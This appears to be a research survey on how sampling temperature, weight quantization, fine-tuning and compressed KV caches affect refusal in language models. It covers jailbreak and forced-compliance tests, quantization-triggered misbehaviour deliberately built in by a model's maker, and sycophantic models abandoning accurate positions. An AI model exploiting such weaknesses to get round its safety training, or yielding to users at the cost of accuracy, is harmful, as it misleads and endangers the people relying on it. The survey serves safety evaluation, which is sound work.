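Greedy decoding ignores the random seed, so the first row of the table should contain zeros. Larsen found two reasons why it doesn't. One is that the text of the replies varied. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical replies for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen says the likely cause is rounding that differs from run to run when a server processes prompts in batches. Greedy decoding can be repeatable under other conditions. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models on a single Apple computer and got the same text every time.

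The other reason is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. It gave inconsistent labels to identical replies for 1 of 643 Llama prompts and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts. The labels of 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts varied at T = 0, and at least those 9 varied because of the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of that model's replies, it could account for about 50 of the 81. For Llama, the same calculation gives one or two prompts out of 45. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models, so it is unclear how much of Qwen 3's 12.0% comes from the model.

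### Temperature and quantization together

The laptop user from the opening example ran a 4-bit copy and also raised the temperature. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested both changes together in nine chat models from six families, at three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They completed 161 of the 162 combinations of model, precision and temperature. Six models judged about 322,000 replies, or 2,000 per combination.

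Sampling caused more instability than quantization. In vulnerable models, the rate at which decisions flipped reached 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average rate of harmful replies changed only modestly. Quantization to 4 bits left the harmful rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It was already the weakest model at full precision, which fits the margin account.

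Prasad and Pal also computed an interaction index, which is positive if the two changes together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they do less. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the two changes did not systematically compound. Adding their separate effects therefore gives a reasonable, usually pessimistic estimate of the combined damage.

This finding is about averages, so the effects could still compound on particular prompts. Suppose we start with greedy decoding at full precision, and quantization then lowers every margin by one logit.

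| Refusal at T = 1, full precision | Loss from sampling at T = 1 | Loss from quantization | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 points | 0 points | 12.5 points |
| 60% | 40 points | 100 points | 64 points |

For the firm refusal, quantization and sampling together lower the chance of refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the smaller margin left by quantization doesn't change the greedy answer but does matter under sampling. For the borderline refusal, the combined drop is much smaller than the sum, because quantization has already changed the greedy answer to compliance and sampling brings some refusals back. An index near zero could therefore come from a mixture of firm and borderline refusals.

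Kaya's experiments also compare sampling with quantization, but under harder conditions, with a compliant opening already written into the reply. At T = 0.7, with top-p and top-k on, two runs of the same 16-bit weights received different labels on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. When one of the two runs used a 4-bit build, the figures were 18.1% and 19.4%. Neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. There was a detectable difference in Qwen2.5-3B on a finer measure, the variance of each prompt's label over three runs, which rose from 0.075 to 0.103. The 4-bit build therefore made that model's individual answers less predictable than sampling alone did.

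### Very high temperatures

Most developers recommend temperatures of about 1 or below, but people who want varied text sometimes go higher. Howard and colleagues tested seven models at T = 2, including recent Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 models, with truncation to keep the text coherent. On prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of sampled replies were still coherent refusals. Across models and datasets, the figure ranged from 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on jailbreak-style prompts, to 97.9%, for Gemma-4-12B on a more standard set.

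In the two-way model, a prompt must be refused about 99.2% of the time at T = 1 to still be refused 91.9% of the time at T = 2. So the tested language models refuse most such prompts with very high probability. Still, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

The measure also starts from greedy refusals, so randomness can only lower it, and it leaves out prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses at T = 2. Some of the original refusals were over-refusals, and losing those does no harm. When the greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, only between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples at T = 2 were harmful.

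Results from Qwen2.5-7B suggest how refusals get lost. On prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched a known refusal opening, and the rest were refusals in different words. Whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding was in effect determined before the reply began, since in all seven models a simple classifier could predict it almost perfectly from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Sampling noise then sometimes changed the outcome.

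Howard and colleagues use this regularity to protect refusals. Their method decodes greedily and checks after each token whether the text still matches the opening of a typical refusal. The user receives the greedy refusal if the text keeps matching; otherwise, the method discards the text and samples a new reply at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2 to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. The method preserves refusals the model would make under greedy decoding, including mistaken ones, but it doesn't help with harmful prompts that the model would answer under greedy decoding.

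### After further fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune already aligned models for their own tasks, which often weakens refusal even if the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined whether temperature matters more after this kind of fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions, five times each with different random seeds. They sent the fine-tuned models 440 unsafe requests at T = 0 and at T = 0.7.

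The Llama-based models fulfilled more of the requests at T = 0.7 in every configuration, averaged over the five training runs. The Mistral-based models showed no discernible effect. Even for Llama, the ranges across training runs overlapped so much that someone who trained only one model might have reached the opposite conclusion. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama-based models fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests at T = 0.7 across the five seeds. That spread reflects chance in both sampling and training.

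The direction of the Llama result is a little surprising because these models answered most of the prompts, and in the two-way model, a higher temperature should produce more refusals on prompts that a model usually answers. One possible explanation is the example above with three compliant openings, where greedy decoding refuses more often than sampling because refusals share one opening. Fraser and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why Mistral differed.

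### Preferences, sycophancy and honesty

Evidence about other aligned behaviors is thin. Theory suggests that strongly trained preferences should largely survive higher temperatures. Slocum and colleagues consider a case in which 80% of raters prefer one reply to another and the KL penalty is β = 0.1. If the reference model is indifferent between the two, the optimal policy gives the preferred reply with probability 99.9999%. If the replies differed by a single token, that probability would still be 99.9% at T = 2 and would fall to 80% only at T = 10.

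The text usually breaks down long before that. When Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO and sampled short stories at T = 1.4, many of the stories contained strings that were not words. Human readers would like these stories less because they are less fluent, but the model's learned preferences may be intact.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured preferences more directly by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between outcomes and fitting a scale to their answers. It reports correlations above 0.99 between average preferences at different temperatures. The standard procedure asked each question ten times, so the result concerns averages and would not reveal unstable single answers.

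*SPINE* (2026) tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by having a simulated user argue with DeepSeek V4 Pro over many turns. By turn 25, the model had given up its position in 91% to 93% of cases at all four temperatures tested, with no consistent trend. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a higher temperature to increase them, but the results at turn 5 were also similar across temperatures.

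*Beacon* (2025) measured sycophancy by having models choose between two replies. Moderate temperatures changed the style and tone of their answers. At high temperatures, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B stopped following the required answer format, while Mixtral 8×7B kept to it. Answers that can't be parsed can't be scored for sycophancy, so the test can't show whether they became more sycophantic. None of these studies measured whether a model makes more false statements, or conceals more information, as the temperature rises.

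## Does quantizing the weights weaken refusal?

Ordinary 4-bit quantization weakens refusal in some models, strengthens it in others, and often makes no measurable difference. The main studies disagree even when they test the same model quantized with the same method. The most likely reason is that refusal depends on the particular rounding errors in each quantized version, which can differ greatly between versions with the same number of bits.

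### How each method picks its rounded values

Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest grid point, regardless of that weight's role in the network. Other methods choose grid points more carefully.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, try to preserve what each layer computes. They run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. For a layer with weights W, they look for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize the squared error in the layer's output:

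‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to offset the error. Suppose two weights are 0.34 and 0.33, the grid spacing is 0.1, and both weights always receive the same input. Together they contribute 0.67 times that input. Round-to-nearest gives 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.6 in total. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.4. The total is 0.7, so the output error falls from 0.07 to 0.03 times the input, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value. GPTQ also moved the weights further in Kaya's builds of Llama-3.2-3B, where it changed a typical weight matrix by 11.1% of its norm, compared with 9.3% for round-to-nearest.

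*AWQ* (2023), short for activation-aware weight quantization, protects the weights that affect a layer's output most. *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains that the method finds them by looking for channels with large or highly variable activations. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor to compensate. With a grid spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 would normally round to 0.3. Doubled to 0.68, it rounds to 0.7, which acts like 0.35 once the input is halved, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. According to *Distribution-Aware Companding Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), the software chooses the factor by trying several candidates and keeping the one that gives the smallest output error on calibration data.

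The k-quants are a family of formats for llama.cpp, the program that Ollama uses to run models. llama.cpp stores models in GGUF files. The k-quants aim to keep the weights themselves close to the originals. According to *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), a 4-bit k-quant divides the weights into blocks of 256, each containing eight groups of 32. The software sets a scale and a minimum for each group, then rounds those numbers too to save space. In a name like Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, K marks the family, and M stands for the medium-sized variant.

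None of these methods includes refusal in its objective. GPTQ and AWQ try to preserve a layer's output on calibration data, which is usually general text. If that text contains few refusals, an error that affects only refusals barely changes the objective. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that the usual objectives treat all tokens alike, whereas the effect of safety training is concentrated in the tokens whose probabilities it changed most. They propose a different objective, and *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* proposes a repair after quantization.

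Perplexity, the usual check on a finished build, can also miss a loss of safety training. It measures how badly a model predicts a sample of ordinary text, so lower is better. Wee and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.23 for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 6.14 for its base version, which has had no safety training. A build that drifted back toward the base model could therefore score better as it lost its safety training.

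### Audits that disagree

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found no quantization method that was consistently safest. The audit eventually covered 66 quantized variants, but an earlier version, with four methods and two main models, shows the problem clearly. In that version, each build of a model answered 1,067 risky questions, and Gemma 2 27B judged the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies judged safe.

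| Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit, QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2-bit, QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the network unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AQLM and QUIP# round several weights together to an entry in a shared table. Llama's replies were safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QUIP# at 4, so using fewer bits did not always make a model less safe.

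Five linguists also labeled replies from some of the Llama builds. They judged 90.6% of the original's replies safe, 90.8% of the 4-bit QUIK build's, and 78.8% of the 2-bit QUIP# build's. About half of the 2-bit build's drop came from gibberish or repeated text, which reflects lost ability more than weakened refusal.

The results also depended on the test. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama with its refusal direction removed. On their own questions, its share of safe replies was about 30 percentage points below the original's, but on the older and easier XSafety questions the gap was about 10 points. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, both models scored 73.9%. Wee and colleagues used SafetyBench to measure safety, so their scores for quantized models are weak evidence about refusal.

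Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer could skip safety testing for a compressed model that still writes well. The audit covers six models, each with at most about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Six of these combinations are reference versions and 45 are compressed builds. Kadadekar measured text quality with automatic scores, mainly similarity to reference answers, and called a build a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

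Nine builds met that definition, with refusal losses from 12 to 68 points. The largest loss was in a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Kadadekar separately had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge refusals. The table shows the largest change in judged refusal for each format, in percentage points.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in judged refusal | Hidden dangers |
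|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as a cautious minimum that still needs review, and rejects one of the six Q4_K_M builds after considering the other safety measures. The gap between Q4_K_M and the AWQ and GPTQ builds is striking because all of them are nominally 4-bit. Part of the gap may come from the software, since the k-quants ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds came from other libraries.

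To check the judge, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and no hidden danger changed category. An error specific to one judge is therefore unlikely, but both are language models and may share mistakes, and no human labeled the replies. The measured refusal rate still depends heavily on the method. For one Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the rates from phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points. The Q3_K_S build in the table counts as a hidden danger because its directly measured refusal rate fell by 13.6 points, yet the judge found no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S build. The very large losses in the AWQ and GPTQ builds are much less sensitive to the choice of method.

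The mostly neutral 4-bit results of Prasad and Pal, described above, came from AWQ builds, and AWQ also produced three hidden dangers among Kadadekar's five builds. But Prasad and Pal counted harmful replies rather than refusals. If a model stops refusing but gives useless answers, its refusal rate falls without any increase in harmful replies. This could explain some of the disagreement, though neither study tests it.

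### Two models that shifted in opposite directions

Kaya tried to find out why such audits disagree. The study covers the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Its standard 4-bit build uses round-to-nearest quantization in groups of 64. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

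Each comparison is paired, so the original and the build receive the same prompts. Kaya also tested an 8-bit build of each model as a null, a change that should have almost no effect. An 8-bit grid has 255 gaps and a 4-bit grid has 15, so the 8-bit spacing is 17 times finer. Even so, when the opening of the reply was fixed, the 8-bit builds reproduced only 7% to 35% of the originals' replies word for word. Labels flipped on some prompts, as in the earlier Llama-3.2-3B example, but no model's harmful rate shifted detectably. Kaya therefore judged the 4-bit builds by the shifts in their harmful rates.

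There were two main settings. In the forced start, each reply to 562 harmful requests began with eight tokens of a compliant answer, to test whether the model would continue it. In the free start, the models wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past safety training. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful or compliant replies from the original to the 4-bit build, in percentage points.

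| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of harmful replies in the forced start rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after 4-bit quantization. On 101 prompts, the judge labeled only one of the two versions' replies harmful. It was the 4-bit version's on 68 of these and the original's on 33. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if quantization had no net effect (p = 0.0019 after correction).

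Kaya also labeled some of the replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them. The shift estimated from these labels was +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given different labels, and these contribute only 4.4 points. The other 15 points, which account for most of the difference from the judge's figure, come from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge had given both replies the same label. Where the judge had called both replies harmless, each labeled pair represents about 16 prompts, so changing one label moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The human labels are good evidence of the shift's direction, but its size is very uncertain.

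Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its compliance with the jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. Only the 16-bit model complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit model complied on 13. At 8 bits, the rate changed by 1.3 points. Kaya had first noticed the drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, where it was 14.5 points. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on those 200 prompts, but by only 3.8 on the new ones.

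A small shift toward compliance is quite possible for Qwen3-4B, despite the finding of "no significant shift." On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, its 4-bit build complied 3.8 points more often, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.0. It also refused fewer harmless requests written in jailbreak style.

To test how much a reply's opening matters, Kaya reran the jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant opening already in place. Llama-3.2-3B's shift nearly vanished, to −1.3 points. Its 4-bit build evidently differs in how it starts a reply, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift toward compliance in this test, so its forced-start result may depend on the prompts or on how strongly compliant the opening is.

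### Why lower compliance was not better judgment

To check whether a 10-point drop in compliance with jailbreak prompts was an improvement, Kaya gave the models 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Llama-3.2-3B refused 9.5% of them at 16 bits and 15.2% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests from XSTest barely changed.

A simple calculation suggests that the build became more cautious but no better at recognizing harm. The log-odds of not complying with a harmful jailbreak prompt rose by 0.43, and the log-odds of refusing a harmless prompt in the same style rose by 0.54. If quantization had made the model better at recognizing harm, the first figure should have been clearly larger than the second. Instead, the build seems to have moved toward refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, much like the constant offset in the margin that Wu, Dhiman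 and Koshiyama describe. The comparison is rough because Kaya used different labels for harmful and harmless requests. The harmless set was also small, and Kaya had not planned the test on it in advance.

By contrast, over-refusal fell in the two Qwen models. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on the safe XSTest requests fell by 6.4 percentage points, and Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks fell by 8.6 points.

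### Keeping the size of the error but changing its pattern

These shifts have two possible explanations. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might push Qwen2.5-3B toward compliance and Llama-3.2-3B toward refusal, or the direction of each shift might depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error. To distinguish them, Kaya built models with artificial errors of the same size.

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, so that the 4-bit build has weights W + E. If f is the compliance rate and the error is small enough, then

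f(W + aE) ≈ f(W) + a · (∇f · E)

Here a scales the error, and ∇f is the direction in which changing the weights raises compliance fastest. Under this approximation, reversing the error reverses the shift in compliance, and halving the error halves it. A random error is as likely to raise compliance as to lower it, so the effects of many random errors should average about zero. If each model instead had a general tendency to shift in one direction whatever the error, the reversed and random errors would shift its compliance in the same direction as the real one.

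Kaya first added E to the 16-bit weights to confirm that this reproduced the behavior of the real 4-bit build. The mirrored build used W − E. Three shuffled builds kept the same error values but rearranged them within each group of 64 weights. Three Gaussian builds replaced the error with normally distributed noise. In all of these builds, each row of every weight matrix changed by the same total amount as under real rounding. Two more builds used half the real error and twice the real error, respectively. The table gives the shifts in percentage points.

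| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error in 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The results follow the approximation fairly well. The six random errors produced an average shift of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. The mirrored errors produced shifts in the opposite direction from the real errors. Neither mirrored shift was significant on its own, but each was clearly different from the real build's shift. From the mirrored error to the doubled one, the shift was almost proportional to the error, changing by +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

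By the rule Kaya set in advance, both shifts are specific to the rounding error. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B, where random errors produced shifts between −2.5 and +2.7 points, well short of the real +6.2. In Llama-3.2-3B, random errors produced shifts between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. Shuffled errors also produced an average shift of −4.8 points in Llama, nearly half the real one. Some of Llama's added caution may therefore come from a feature that shuffling preserves, such as the set of error values in each group.

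Even if the real error in Llama-3.2-3B was just a large draw from the range of possible random errors, the practical consequence is much the same, because individual errors can shift compliance even when the average shift is near zero. One Gaussian error made that model 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled error made it 7.3 points less compliant. Shifts of this size are compatible with the safety basin that Peng and colleagues found, because these prompts were much closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance than theirs.

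### What fails to predict a shift

Lost capability is easy to measure, but it did not predict lost refusal in these two models. Kaya measured capability by the probability that each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The standard 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.038 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 4% less probable. Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.144 nats, or about 13%, yet its refusal shifted less.

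The clearest warning is the half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B, which lowered the probability of a typical token by about 0.5% and compliance by 5.8 points. An ordinary check of text quality would probably miss such a small change in probability. No real quantizer produces that build, so the result shows that a likelihood check can miss a change in compliance, but not how often this happens in practice.

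Conversely, MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged likelihood more than any other working format in all three models but shifted Qwen2.5-3B by only −0.7 points in the forced start. In the same test, the three builds of that model with evenly spaced 4-bit grids shifted by +4.1 to +8.0 points, and the largest shift came from a build that kept some layers at 6 bits.

Kadadekar found the same inconsistency with different measures. The study compared 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score. In every pairing, the two scores rose together across the builds of some models and moved in opposite directions across the builds of others. Each model had only a few builds, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but they don't support using quality scores in place of a safety test.

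Measurements inside the network were little better indicators of lost refusals. The refusal direction hardly changes. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.97 in every quantized build Kadadekar examined, including builds that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far the activations moved along the direction. In the forced start, activations in the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B moved by 0.80 toward compliance, and those in the mirrored build moved slightly the other way, as expected. But the 4-bit build's activations moved by 1.42 toward compliance in the free start, where its behavior did not measurably change. The correlations across builds described earlier were also weak.

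Kadadekar also identified the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but the ratio was no higher in the dangerous builds. The wording of refusals was more informative. The variety of ways a build opened its refusals tended to rise as refusal fell (a correlation of −0.78). A score based on four such features flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, while clearing 23 of the 45 builds. Kadadekar fitted the score to those same builds, so it might do worse on new ones.

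### Why the build matters more than the number of bits

Kaya tried other quantizers in the two settings where the standard 4-bit build had shifted. AWQ produced nearly the same shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but no detectable shift in Llama-3.2-3B. GPTQ made Llama-3.2-3B 5.2 points less compliant, about half the standard build's shift. Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it was too badly damaged. All of these builds use 4.5 bits per weight.

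The k-quant format Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model. Its estimates were −1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, both in the opposite direction to the standard build's. It still changed the labels on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts, but the changes mostly canceled out. Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight in these models, slightly more than the standard build. The extra bits can't fully explain the result, because a round-to-nearest build in groups of 32 also uses 5 bits and shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points.

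Quantization errors that point in almost unrelated directions can evidently shift refusal in the same direction, so it is hard to predict a new build's shift from how closely its error resembles one already tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ's error had a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the round-to-nearest error, and its shift went in the same direction. MXFP4's error had a similarity of only 0.07, yet MXFP4 reduced compliance by 16.0 points, more than the standard build did.

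The audits conflict even over the same model and method. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal fell by 22.7 points under AWQ and 20.9 under GPTQ, whereas in Kaya's it showed no detectable shift under AWQ and the model complied less under GPTQ. The two studies quantized the model with different software and used different prompts and measures of refusal, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the conflict. Knowing that a build uses AWQ therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is the same build that someone else tested for safety.

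The two studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M, which changed judged refusal by less than 3 points in both. That makes it a more promising 4-bit format for small models, but Kadadekar's rejected build is a reason not to assume it is safe. At 8 bits, none of Kaya's builds changed a rate significantly after correction, and Kadadekar's four Q8_0 builds changed judged refusal by at most 2.6 points.

These results concern accidental errors. Egashira and colleagues showed that a model's maker can also deliberately build it to behave well in full precision and badly once quantized.

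The effect of 4-bit quantization on refusal therefore depends on the particular build, so testing the original model or another 4-bit build can't replace testing that one. The size of the effect in larger models is less clear. Kadadekar tested models only up to about 7 billion weights, and Kaya's matched errors cover two models with about 3 billion each, under greedy decoding. Shewale and colleagues found fewer close decisions in larger reward models, which suggests that refusal in larger chat models may also be harder to shift.

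## Do compressed caches and approximate activations weaken refusal?

The rounding errors in a compressed cache depend on the text, unlike those in quantized weights, because the software rounds keys and values as it computes them. Compressing the cache doesn't change the model file, so a safety test that runs the model with an ordinary cache would miss any damage from the compression.

Storing the cache at 4 bits would shrink it from 42 gigabytes to about 11 in the earlier Llama-3-70B example. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou call cache quantization a production default in the serving programs vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang. In their vLLM test, however, the automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits.

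### How one large channel can erase a small one

Each position in a key or value vector is called a channel. A few channels, known as outliers, take much larger values than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the outliers widen the spacing between quantized values for the rest, just as one large weight does for its group.

Suppose one channel ranges from −50 to 50, another ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and both are quantized on the same grid. At 4 bits, the grid points are 100 / 15, or about 6.7, apart. If one of them is at zero, every value in the small channel rounds to zero, while values in the large channel are off by at most 3.3, a small fraction of its range. At 6 bits the spacing is 1.6, which still erases the small channel, and at 8 bits it is 0.39, which leaves that channel three possible values. With its own 4-bit grid, the small channel would have a spacing of about 0.07 and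 could use all 16 values.

### Refusal in eleven models

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. They rounded only the cache, used greedy decoding and had a safety classifier label the replies. Their main measure is the share of full-precision refusals that turn into compliance:

conditional flip = (requests refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits) / (requests refused at 16 bits)

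This measure counts flips in only one direction, so the table also gives the overall refusal rate. The results are for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Arrows point from the result with the 16-bit cache to the result with the compressed one.

| Model and cache | Refusals lost (%) | Refusal rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2 | 63.1 → 61.9 | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3 | 99.0 → 10.0 | 6.52 → 44,985 |
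| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 20.1 | 91.9 → 74.6 | 5.30 → 6.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 1.7 | 93.1 → 96.3 | 6.43 → 30.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 0.8 | 99.0 → 98.3 | 7.73 → 11.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 91.8 | 99.0 → 8.1 | 7.73 → 2,589 |

Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as a silent failure because 15.2% of its refusals changed to compliance while its perplexity rose only 3%. The refusal rates imply that 50 requests flipped to compliance and 44 flipped to refusal, a net drop of only 1.2 points in the refusal rate. The flips still exceed background noise, since an 8-bit cache changed only 2.7% of the model's refusals to compliance.

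Qwen2.5-7B changed sharply, but almost any quality check would have caught the failure. On a smaller test, it lost 27.8% of its refusals at 6 bits, where its perplexity was 1,803. Its pass rate on a test of simple, checkable instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a model that still worked but refused less. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by about a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to nearly five times its original value, but it refused slightly more often. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will keep refusing. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the eleven models whose refusal rate on AdvBench fell by more than 4 points.

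At 2 bits, the models refused safe prompts and answered unsafe ones. On XSTest, Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could no longer tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but in that case Yi should have refused both at similar rates. It refused at most 58% of the unsafe prompts, well below its rate on the safe ones. The classifier may have inflated the refusal rate on safe prompts, since in another of their experiments it labeled short, garbled replies from Llama-3.1-8B as refusals. Perplexity at 2 bits was about 100 or higher in every model, so these results mostly describe models that no longer work.

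Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 harmful requests with two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) caches. The model lost 7.1% of its refusals with the e4m3 format and 30.3% with e5m2, whereas it had lost 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit integer cache. Floating-point formats space their values in proportion to size, so small numbers keep their relative precision, and outliers erasing small channels can't easily explain these losses. But e5m2 can be off by about 11% on any number, including the largest, so Qwen's refusals may depend partly on precise values in its outlier channels. The test covered only Qwen2.5-7B, the most fragile of the eleven models.

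Xu and colleagues tested two models with up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before the requests. Surprisingly, the problem showed no clear trend as the text got longer. However, 8,192 tokens is still short compared with the conversations for which people most need compression.

### Which channels does refusal depend on?

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that models differ in where refusal-related information lies relative to the outliers. They describe three failure modes:

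- Outlier-crushes-safety: refusal depends on small channels, which the shared grid erases. Separate scales should restore it.
- Outlier-as-safety: refusal depends on the outlier channels, which already get most of the grid's resolution, so separate scales help little.
- Multi-layer dilution: refusal depends on many layers, so repairing one of them is not enough.

To diagnose a model, they round the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and find the layer where this flips the most refusals. They then compare a shared scale with separate scales in that layer. The result is the Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

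PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with one shared scale)

In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer flipped 33 of 48 refusals with a shared scale and 15 with separate scales. Separate scales therefore reduced the number of flips by 54.5% (PCR = 1 − 15/33). A high PCR suggests that outliers make the shared scale too coarse to preserve the channels that matter.

The theory makes a similar prediction for squared rounding error. If R_c is the range of channel c and R is the largest range in the layer, separate scales reduce the error in the refusal-related channels by a fraction

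1 − average(R_c²) / R²

In the earlier example, this reduction is 99.99% if refusal depends on the small channel and zero if it depends on the large one. The formula assumes that values span many grid points. The erased channel's values don't, but the reduction would still be above 99% if they were evenly distributed.

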